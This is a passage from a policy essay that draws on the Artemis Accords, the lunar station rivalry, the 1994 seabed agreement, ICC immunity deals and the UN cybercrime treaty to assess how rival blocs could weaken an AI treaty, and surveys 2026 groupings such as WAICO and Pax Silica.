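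China could not have joined the American lunar programme on ordinary terms. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause Congress attaches to NASA's annual funding, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress specifically authorises the project or the project passes a security review. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries established the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Signatories promise, among other things, to share scientific data, help people in distress and avoid interfering with one another's activities.

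Any state may sign the Artemis Accords, including China. The main attraction is the chance to work with NASA, which has invited every signatory to contribute to its planned Moon Base, as Dooren (2026) reports in *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*. The Wolf Amendment would exclude China from most of that work. China could have taken on the Accords' commitments and received little in return, which made them a very poor accession offer.

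In March 2021 China and Russia signed a memorandum to build the International Lunar Research Station (ILRS), and they presented a plan that June. They intend to fly five joint missions to place modules in orbit and on the lunar surface. Russia's main job is to build a nuclear power unit, according to Interfax's *К российско-китайскому проекту по созданию базы на Луне присоединились 14 стран*, a report on figures from the Russian space agency Roscosmos.

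The Wolf Amendment legally shut out China but did not apply to Russia, its partner in founding the ILRS. Russia had worked with NASA on the International Space Station for two decades, but in 2020 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Rogozin, complained that the American plan for a station in lunar orbit was too centred on the United States. Russia still ended up in the same project as China, so exclusion was not necessary to produce a rival. The ban's effect on China is harder to judge, because Congress passed it out of existing rivalry, but it did remove the chance to find out whether China would have cooperated.

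Vietnam, once a member of Comecon, became the 78th signatory of the Artemis Accords in late October 2026, according to NASA. That is more than double the 36 signatories SpaceNews counted in early 2024. Also in October 2026, Roscosmos put the ILRS at sixteen countries, including Russia and China, plus two international organisations. Guangming Online's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026) gives China's figure as 17 countries and international organisations, and more than 50 research institutions. The two totals match if China did not count itself.

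But they may match only by accident. Farahani reports in *چین از سایر کشورها دعوت کرد* that China was already giving the figure of 17 for April 2025, and that its goal is to recruit 50 countries, 500 institutions and 5,000 scientists. Roscosmos reported twelve partner countries besides the two founders in May 2024 and fourteen in October 2026. By either count, recruitment has been slow. Comparing the totals directly still overstates the Accords' advantage, because signing a list of principles costs a government much less than building equipment for a lunar base.

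The leaders have also let their partners join both the ILRS and the Artemis Accords. Thailand joined the ILRS in April 2024 and signed the Accords that December, becoming the first country in both, SpaceNews reported. Senegal was the second, according to Payload's *ILRS Member Senegal Joins Artemis Accords*. In Lao Dong's *The first country to join both the US and Chinese space initiatives*, the consultant John Sheldon says that neither China nor the United States restricts dual membership. Some states that have signed only the Accords also work with China. Its Chang'e-6 and Chang'e-7 missions include instruments from France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, according to the American Institute of Physics.

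The overlap may be larger than these reports suggest. In May 2024 a Roscosmos official named Turkey and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that had joined the ILRS. The Emirates were a founding signatory of the Accords, and Turkey signed them at a NASA ceremony at the end of August 2026. Roscosmos may have been counting university agreements or looser promises of cooperation, because if the Emirates had joined as a country, Thailand would not have been the first country in both groups.

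States not committed to either side benefit from having two lunar programmes, because they can send an instrument to the Moon with China and also apply to join NASA's base. An AI treaty could not allow the same freedom so easily. A state that received advanced chips under the treaty and also belonged to a rival bloc could pass the chips on to that bloc, so the treaty's founders might themselves have to make states choose between the two. That would push some states towards the rival.

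The ILRS has not stopped the Accords from growing, but China, the other leading lunar power, has not agreed to their principles, including the one against interference. Both programmes are aiming for the region around the lunar south pole, and the Accords' seventy-eight signatures would not make up for China's absence if the two ever wanted the same landing site. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if most of the world's states joined but one of the few that could train a dangerous model did not.

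### Followers, technology and money

All three parallel organisations needed followers, but Moscow and Beijing recruited them differently. Stalin could order Czechoslovakia to stay away from Paris because he had a strong Communist party in its government and a far larger army next door. China cannot compel Thailand or Senegal in this way, so it has to offer them something they want. This leaves its partners freer to leave but also gives them less reason to resent it. If Walt is right that a shared threat holds alliances together better than gifts do, countries should find it easy to join a group like the ILRS, and their ties to it should be fairly easy to weaken.

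The followers also differed in what they could contribute. Czechoslovakia brought substantial industry to Comecon. Most of the countries that joined the International Lunar Research Station in 2023, such as Venezuela, Azerbaijan and Belarus, add more to its membership count than to its engineering. An AI bloc of states without chips, spare electricity or researchers would give its leader diplomatic cover and some customers, but they might not be worth the share of the benefits they would receive.

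A state that wants to lead a rival bloc has little leverage without its own technology. In 1964 the Europeans were richer than the Soviet bloc in most respects and had good reasons to dislike Intelsat's terms, but they signed because they could not build the satellites. Russia's part in the ILRS shows that a state can still make large promises on an old reputation. It has promised a lunar power station by 2036, although its only attempt to land on the Moon since 1976 ended in a crash in 2023, as Space Daily's *Russia has committed to a joint lunar power station with China* (2026) points out. Russia can promise this partly because China has working landers.

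How long a bloc's followers stay content depends on money. In 1947 the Soviet Union could not match American aid, so it relied on coercion. Later, after oil prices jumped in 1973, it sold oil to its Comecon partners for years at well below the world price, and economists still argue about how large the subsidy was. The leader of an AI bloc would face similar bills for data centres and electricity, and would have to replace its partners' hardware every few years.

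China has the technology and money today, and enough diplomatic reach to gather partners, even if it cannot stop them from working with others too. Russia would struggle to supply any of the three on the scale an AI programme needs. If the United States and China founded the treaty together, as MIRI proposes, the powers left out could therefore refuse to join but would find it hard to lead a serious rival. MacAskill's version would leave out China, which could lead one.

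## Agreements made to weaken or replace a treaty: the seabed, the criminal court and cybercrime

An outside power can work against a treaty without building an organisation like Comecon. It may need only a counter-agreement, meaning an agreement among outsiders designed to weaken, replace or force changes in an existing treaty. A counter-agreement can cost very little because it needs no headquarters or staff. The states that sign it can often stay in the original treaty.

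The United States used a rival agreement against the seabed-mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and other states eventually rewrote those rules. It later signed about a hundred bilateral agreements to keep Americans from being handed over to the International Criminal Court (ICC), many of them with the court's members. Russia disliked a European treaty on cybercrime and persuaded the United Nations to negotiate another.

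### The seabed and the 1994 revision

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper and cobalt lie on the Pacific floor, about five kilometres down and outside any country's jurisdiction. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared such resources "the common heritage of mankind". Governments then argued for twelve years over who should mine them (United Nations, 1998). Developed countries wanted an international authority that would license private companies, developing countries wanted a public enterprise to mine on everyone's behalf, and the 1982 convention allowed both.

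President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. His government still accepted and followed its rules on shipping and coastal waters. It objected that the seabed mining rules limited production, made companies hand over technology and gave the United States too little say. The State Department later set out these complaints in a report printed in the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994).

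Washington already had an alternative in a 1980 law that allowed American companies to mine in international waters under American licences until a treaty was in place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). But an American licence could not stop a French or Japanese company from claiming the same patch of seabed. In August 1984 the United States therefore signed the *Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters* with Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The parties agreed not to license an area that another party's applicant had already claimed. They also promised not to allow any mining before 1988, according to the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad.

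Another clause, reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission, left each government's position on the convention unchanged, which made it easy for the allies to take part. Five of the seven allies had also signed the convention by the end of 1984, and France and Japan later registered mine sites under it. The other two, Britain and West Germany, joined the United States in refusing to sign. Even Britain was cautious. When a member of parliament asked about American overtures for a "mini treaty of industrial nations", the minister, Malcolm Rifkind, said the government was still reviewing its policy on the convention and described the August agreement as a way to avoid overlapping claims (Hansard, 1984).

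The eight states were hardly a bloc, but they had most of the money and technology that seabed mining would need. No major industrialised country ratified the 1982 text as it stood, and in 1990 the UN Secretary-General started informal talks on the problem. In November 1993 the convention received its sixtieth ratification, which meant it would enter into force a year later. Its members faced running an international mining authority without the states they had expected to pay for it. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement on the mining rules by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

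The new agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfers of technology. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the mining authority's executive council and required consensus among the main contributors on financial decisions. States no longer had to finance the public enterprise, and the United States and a few allies could block the decision it needed to begin work. Companies with American licences could keep their sites on terms as good as any earlier claimant's. The State Department said the changes met American objections. It had an interest in saying so, because it was trying to persuade the Senate to approve them, but the changes do cover every major complaint.

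The concessions were also easier to make because the Cold War had ended, more governments favoured free markets, and metal prices had made seabed mining unattractive. Developing countries were giving up a share of revenue that nobody was earning, and by 1998 some experts expected no commercial mining until well after 2000. The founders of an AI treaty could not count on such low stakes, because the value of what they were dividing would probably rise during negotiations.

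Most of the holdouts then joined. Germany acceded in 1994, France and Japan ratified in 1996, and Britain acceded in 1997. China and Russia also joined in those years. The convention now has about 170 parties, but the United States has still not joined.

### Why Washington still did not join

President Clinton sent the convention and the new agreement to the Senate in October 1994. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block it. The full Senate has never voted on the convention. The Obama administration made a serious attempt to win approval in 2012. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, testified that only a party to the convention could benefit from its secure rights to mining sites, and reminded senators that the text had changed to suit American demands. Tennant (2012) reported in *LOST Will Not Be Ratified This Year, DeMint Says* that by July, 34 Republican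 senators had said they would vote against the convention.

Opponents thought the United States could have the benefits without joining. Groves (2012), in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that American law and bilateral agreements already provided a legal framework for mining. He thought membership would subject American companies to an unelected international body. The central disagreement is whether a company would risk its money on a claim that most governments do not recognise, which nobody could settle in 2012 because nobody was mining.

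That may change soon. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to speed up seabed mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied under the 1980 American law instead of waiting for the International Seabed Authority, which has not finished its rules for commercial mining. In April 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, found that the firm's main request met the law's requirements. The request covers about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in the firm's first application a year earlier, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

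In May the agency certified a separate exploration application for about 122,000 square kilometres, according to the Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Certification only lets the environmental review begin, although the headline calls it a license approval. Conservation groups sued over it on 30 September, saying the agency had withheld documents the public had a right to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). A second company has cleared an early stage of the process. In November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its main application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

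An American permit would not settle the older argument, because parties to the convention have promised not to recognise mining claims made outside it. The United States has already lost influence by staying out. It has no vote in the Seabed Authority and cannot obtain the authority's contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2024), the authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by March 2024, including five to China, more than to any other country.

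### Exemptions from the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, lets it try nationals of member states wherever they commit these crimes, and anyone who commits them on a member's territory. The United States, which has troops in dozens of countries, objected that the court could try American soldiers without American consent. The court's defenders reply that the treaty puts no obligation on the United States. They argue that a state can already try foreigners for crimes on its own soil, and that joining only lets an international court do so as well.

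American negotiators in Rome won several limits on the court's power. The court may act only when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. Judges must approve any investigation that the prosecutor opens on his or her own initiative, and the UN Security Council can suspend a case for a year at a time. But the other states refused to require the accused person's government to consent to a prosecution. They adopted the statute on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel voted against it. President Clinton signed it in December 2000, on the last possible day, but the Bush administration announced in May 2002 that the United States would not become a party.

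That August Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which restricted American cooperation with the court. It authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans held by the court, which earned it the nickname "the Hague Invasion Act". Most of the court's members also stood to lose American military aid under the act. NATO members and some other close allies were exempt, and the president could waive the cut for any country that signed a bilateral immunity agreement promising not to hand Americans over to the court.

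These agreements relied on Article 98 of the Rome Statute, which bars the court from asking a state to surrender someone if this would break certain agreements with that person's home country. The statute's negotiators mainly had in mind agreements on troops stationed abroad. The Bush administration wanted promises that covered every American, and the European Union argued that this went beyond what the article allowed.

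More than 100 governments signed, including over forty members of the court, and more than fifty publicly refused. In July 2003 Washington suspended military aid to 35 countries, and from late 2004 Congress threatened to cut some economic aid too. Romania and Israel were among the first to sign, followed by many small or poor states that depended on American help. Most of the European Union refused, as did Brazil and South Africa. Latvia refused although it had sent troops to Iraq to support the American war, according to Global Dispatches' *The Trump Administration Just Declared War on the International Criminal Court*.

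In a 2007 study in the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientist Judith Kelley compared the countries that signed with those that refused. Dependence on the United States did not fully explain which countries signed. Members of the court with a strong rule of law at home were more likely to refuse, even when refusing could hurt them, and she concluded that some governments keep a commitment because they think they should. This is encouraging for a treaty's founders, but it applies best to states that have already joined and usually keep their legal promises. Rivals might more easily win over a government with weak courts and an urgent need for chips.

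The aid cuts also hurt the United States by giving the states that refused its counter-agreement a reason to find another supplier. American commanders complained that China was offering military training to Latin American countries that had lost US training, and in 2006 the Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, compared the policy to shooting oneself in the foot. Congress removed the penalties on military aid between 2006 and 2008.

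Nobody has tested the agreements in a surrender case, because the court has never charged an American. Afghanistan signed one in 2002, but this did not prevent the court from authorising an inquiry there in 2020 that included alleged crimes by American forces. In 2021, after the first Trump administration had imposed sanctions on the previous prosecutor, her successor gave the allegations against Americans low priority.

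### From exemptions to sanctions

The second Trump administration has gone much further. A February 2025 order authorised new sanctions, which by December 2025 covered the eleven judges and prosecutors listed in Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'*. By then the court had issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, although Israel, like the United States, is not a member. In July 2026 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to dismantle the court. The United States would press countries to withdraw, especially those that receive American protection or security aid, according to JNS's *Trump admin launches campaign to dismantle ICC ‘brick by brick, if necessary’*.

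On 9 October the administration sanctioned the court as a whole, but licensed much of its routine business until April 2027 to give members time to negotiate. According to JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026), Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." Eight American allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, issued a joint statement supporting the court.

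The sanctions can hurt the court even though its members have not changed its treaty. The court depends on banks, insurers and software companies that do business in the United States. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that it has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries early. The paper also says that seven countries announced their withdrawal within a year. Washington was not responsible for all seven. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose military governments are close to Russia, announced theirs in September 2025, long before Rubio's campaign. Diplomats say that Russia is also lobbying states to leave. Hungary has cancelled its withdrawal, according to headlines in Népszava.

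The court's opponents have begun to act together. At a recent summit, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration that the court and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). Human Rights Watch is not neutral, because it is suing the administration over the sanctions. None of the three powers has promised to build anything in the court's place. John Bellinger, a former State Department legal adviser who thinks the court is seriously flawed, objects to this lack of a replacement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The ICC Has Real Flaws*.

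When the court's 125 members met at the end of November, they had no concrete plan to amend the Rome Statute. According to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), diplomats thought the members might clarify when the court can prosecute the sitting leaders of non-member states, and one mentioned an exemption for soldiers on international missions. Members were unlikely to agree to immunity for all nationals of non-members. An amendment would need the support of two-thirds of the members and then a round of ratifications, and members could not vote on one before December 2027, eight months after the licences run out.

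### A second cybercrime treaty

Members of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime with several other countries, including the United States, and the Council opened it for signature in 2001. The convention defines offences such as hacking and helps police obtain digital evidence from abroad. Russia belonged to the Council of Europe at the time but never signed. Its main objection was to Article 32(b), which lets police in one participating country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority over the data consents.

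Russia said this violated its sovereignty. In 2000 FBI agents had lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and copied files from computers in Russia without asking the Russian government. The hackers had not consented, so Article 32(b) would not have covered that operation, but the case helps explain why Russia disliked any right to access data across borders.

In 2017 Russia circulated its own draft cybercrime convention at the United Nations. In December 2018 it persuaded the General Assembly, by 94 votes to 59, to ask for a report on cybercrime. A year later the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to write a treaty. China, Belarus and Venezuela were among the sponsors, while the United States and the European Union's members voted against. Russia recruited its supporters without offering them much technology or money. Many developing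 countries had not helped write the Budapest Convention and could join it only by invitation, so a UN treaty gave them a say.

The losing side took part in the negotiations, and in 2021 it helped win a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for decisions on substance if consensus failed. Russia then lacked the votes to pass its own draft. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 24 December 2024. Many of the offences in it come from the Budapest Convention. It has no equivalent of Article 32(b), but it also leaves out much of the longer list of crimes Russia wanted, including offences related to extremism. Negotiators can still add crimes through a later protocol.

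RTB News' *UN Cybercrime Treaty to be Signed in Hanoi to Tackle Global Offences* (2025) noted that activists and technology companies have criticised the treaty over possible human-rights abuses. Their main worry is that members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one that carries a sentence of at least four years. In some countries, criticising the government is such a crime. Supporters reply that the treaty forbids any reading of it that would suppress human rights, and that a state can refuse a request if it suspects political persecution. In the last round of talks, Iran tried to delete several of these safeguards and lost by wide margins. Critics answer that refusal is optional, so the safeguards may do little when two repressive governments want to help each other.

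Seventy-two countries signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States did not sign. Estonia, a member of the Budapest Convention, became the 78th signatory in June 2026, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported, and Indonesia followed in September. By 8 October the total was 95, according to a Russian prosecutor quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam in *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026).

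Ratification has been much slower. In April, Vietnam became only the third country to ratify the treaty, which needs forty ratifications. Carl Thayer, an Australian academic cited in VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*, thought the rest might arrive before the end of the year, but that looks optimistic.

The Budapest Convention had 64 parties when the General Assembly voted in 2019 and has about 80 now, despite Russia's campaign. It grew partly because its members recruited new ones during that campaign. Police in those countries can still use Article 32(b) among themselves. Russia has gained a global treaty without that clause, which it disliked, but its opponents wrote much of the text and still have the Budapest Convention.

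### How each method would work against an AI treaty

A state outside a treaty can force a revision when the members need something from it. Members of the seabed treaty needed rich countries' money, while members of an AI treaty would need the outsider's restraint. They would need it more as the outsider's models became more dangerous, so a capable power would have a reason to keep building during the talks. The members might then loosen their limits and still not get its ratification, as happened with the seabed treaty. The 1994 agreement let states take part provisionally while they ratified it, but only until November 1998. The United States lost its provisional place when that date passed, but the rules written to satisfy it stayed in force. An AI treaty could avoid this by making a concession lapse if the state that demanded it has not ratified by a set date.

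Exemptions might do more damage to an AI treaty than they did to the court. The court can still try a Congolese warlord even if Romania has promised not to surrender Americans to it. But a cap on training runs could fail if even one member with large data centres let an outside power's companies use them uninspected in return for chips or money. Founders could forbid members to make such agreements, and should be careful with any clause that, like Article 98, gives priority to a member's other agreements.

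A power with many diplomatic allies would naturally try to move the subject to the United Nations, because doing so takes votes rather than technology or money. Negotiations there are slow, and the power that starts them may not control the outcome. But a treaty with weaker limits on AI could harm the original without replacing it, because states under pressure to join the original could sign the weaker one and say they had already accepted international rules.

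The United States was the resisting power in two of the three cases, and both times it had helped negotiate the treaty it then refused. MIRI and MacAskill both want the United States to be a founder of an AI treaty, so its partners would have to plan for the possibility that the Senate never ratifies a text the president negotiated.

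## The competing AI groupings of 2026

By late 2026 China and the United States each led an international group for AI, although there was no stewardship treaty for either to join or oppose. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to spread AI technology and agree on technical standards. The United States founded Pax Silica to secure the minerals, chips and data centres that AI depends on, and in June 2026 it persuaded 35 countries to sign an AI Opportunity Statement. Either group could become the core of a rival bloc, depending on what it gives its members, whether they must choose a side, and its leading country's position on limits on AI.

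### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. No country formally announced over the next year that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

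The first signatories were twelve Asian countries, ten African countries, and Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed*, published by the car website Supercar Blondie, gives the full list, and its regional totals match those in Stan's report. The signatories include several large developing countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil.

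Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026): Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. The total had reached 38 within about a month of WAICO's founding, but growth then seems to have stopped. It was still 38 on 9 November, when Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described all 38 as founding members and said that China hoped more countries would join (Yicai, 2026).

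Most of these states have only signed the agreement. China became the first to ratify it on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision by the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026). On 18 November Vesti.ru (2026) reported that the Russian government had accepted the agreement and would notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree taking effect. The date is probably the decree's, because Russian decrees often take effect about a week after publication. If the agreement itself took effect that day, it needed very few ratifications.

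WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states. Klerk.ru also lists joint research, teaching and the coordination of national AI strategies. Neither account mentions any power to inspect data centres, license models or limit training runs, so a member could presumably train an extremely dangerous model while meeting all its obligations.

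Sources differ on how WAICO relates to the United Nations. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system, while Klerk.ru says WAICO treats the UN as the central forum. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and welcomed the organisation. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The same objection would apply to a treaty founded by two or nine states.

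China mostly offers training and software. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on courses and seminars over five years. If all of them went to the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 places a year. China also plans centres for applying AI with the members of BRICS, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the African Union, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*.

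China's models have spread much further than its courses could. Companies such as Alibaba publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million during 2026, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems may fetch the same model many times, but the gap is very large. The models win China influence, but they give other governments little reason to join WAICO, since any country can download Qwen without being a member.

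Chips are the weakest part of the offer. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced processors and the machines that make them, so China probably has few good chips to spare for its partners. The published accounts of WAICO do not mention a common fund for buying chips.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to The Next Web. Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by the time India signed on 20 February 2026, according to Siasat's *India joins US-led strategic alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). Norway became the fifteenth signatory in May, after Finland, Sweden and the Philippines, according to RTTNews' *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Pax Silica had 25 members by the time WAICO had 38.

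American officials want the coalition to cover everything from mines to data centres, so that members depend less on China for minerals and on a few places for chips. The practical benefits are less definite. CIOL's *India Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Coalition to Secure Chips and AI* noted that officials set out no detailed mechanisms when India signed. Norway is to help develop new mineral supplies, and both Norway and the United States promised to keep expanding market access for industry. Other members may hope for easier access to American chips, but nothing in these accounts guarantees it.

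On 15 November ten participants, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security. They also reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their own rules to keep sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration refers to protecting private investment, which suggests that companies would supply much of the money.

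The working group on supply chains could matter a great deal to an AI treaty, because MIRI's and MacAskill's proposals both rely on a few governments to decide who gets advanced chips. Common export controls among Pax Silica's members would be a large step towards that. But Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, so the ten signatories would still need their cooperation.

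The declaration also uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for artificial intelligence in general. The ten governments were not promising to build or prevent superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

In Washington in June 2026, the United States announced an expansion of Pax Silica. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the coalition, also promoted a shared international commitment on AI. The commitment was probably the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries signed that month. The statement is separate from the Pax Silica declaration, so a country can sign one without the other.

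| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | China | United States | United States |
| Began | Proposed July 2025, signed July 2026 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Form | Treaty organisation | Declaration and working groups | Joint statement |
| Signatories | 38 | 25 | 35 |
| Main attraction | Training, standards, open models | Supply chains, investment, possibly chips | A place among America's AI partners |
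| Limits on AI development | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The United States has better models and chips to offer than China, but it is more willing to withhold them. On 12 June it applied export controls to two new models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it had to restrict foreign access, according to Financial Express. Washington may have had sound security reasons. Even so, a government that has seen America cut off a model at short notice has a good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as well, because nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it.

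### The draft letter and the states in between

The State Department has considered making countries choose. It drafted a letter discouraging the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement from joining "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated and did not name China or WAICO. The department had not sent it when The Next Web reported on it, about a month after WAICO's founding. The draft is good evidence of what some American officials want, but it did not yet commit the United States to anything.

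The Next Web says the memberships of WAICO and Pax Silica overlap, but it does not name a country in both. None of the 37 identified members of WAICO is among the fifteen countries that had joined Pax Silica by May. Any country in both must therefore be either one of the ten that joined Pax Silica later or the one WAICO member not yet identified. Most of the overlap may be among the 35 countries in the AI Opportunity Statement, which would explain why the department addressed its letter to them.

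Several governments deal with both sides without formally joining both groups. India belongs to Pax Silica, and also to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, through which China plans to set up its AI centres. The United Arab Emirates is in Pax Silica and BRICS. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica and ASEAN. None of them has to join WAICO to use a Chinese centre or model.

Sending the letter could help or harm the United States. Some governments would probably stay out of WAICO rather than risk losing access to American chips, especially if they expected little from membership beyond a few training places. But the letter would also show them how much they depend on Washington. American aid cuts over the International Criminal Court gave China a similar opportunity. The two lunar programmes avoid this problem by allowing countries to join both. Senegal has done so, and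 is also a founding member of WAICO.

### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

Trump and Xi met in September 2026 and agreed to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would next meet by November. The two governments would also set up a channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War hotline, for communicating about AI incidents. The White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

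The two leaders met in China again in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this, so the public has only the US account of it.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, but both governments published it. The new understanding appears to cover all military decisions, which makes it more ambitious but much harder to interpret. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the principle,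 but warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

Even a precise written promise on this subject would restrict how armed forces use AI but not what companies develop. Washington and Beijing have agreed to open a communication channel, one of the early steps on MIRI's path to a treaty, but they have not declared that they want to limit AI development. The talks are still important evidence against the idea of two closed camps, because the governments leading the rival groups are the two that MIRI wants as founders of the treaty.

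### What the four governments say about limits

Trump is the clearest opponent of international limits. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and he called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". He seems willing to discuss accidents and military use with China while rejecting a treaty that would restrain American companies. Some members of Congress disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

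China talks more favourably about global rules, but it has rejected calls for a slowdown. In Shanghai Xi said that China would balance development and security, using laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". A Chinese position paper released a week after WAICO's founding said that countries have a right to choose their own path in digital technology. China can cite that right against American export controls, and China or any WAICO member could also cite it against foreign inspections of its data centres.

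MIRI reads Chinese sources more hopefully, as a sign that China's leaders could come to support a halt. Some evidence supports this reading. China's AI safety framework of September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks, and prominent Chinese scientists have signed international statements on the subject. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. But he may have meant that safety measures allow faster development. His remark fits Xi's policy of balancing development and security at least as well as it fits a halt.

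The two readings are compatible if Beijing's position depends on who else would stop. China is behind the United States at the frontier, so a slowdown that left each country where it was would preserve the American lead. China might refuse that but accept a halt that applied to both countries and that it could verify. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it would, and Washington has not made an offer that would test it.

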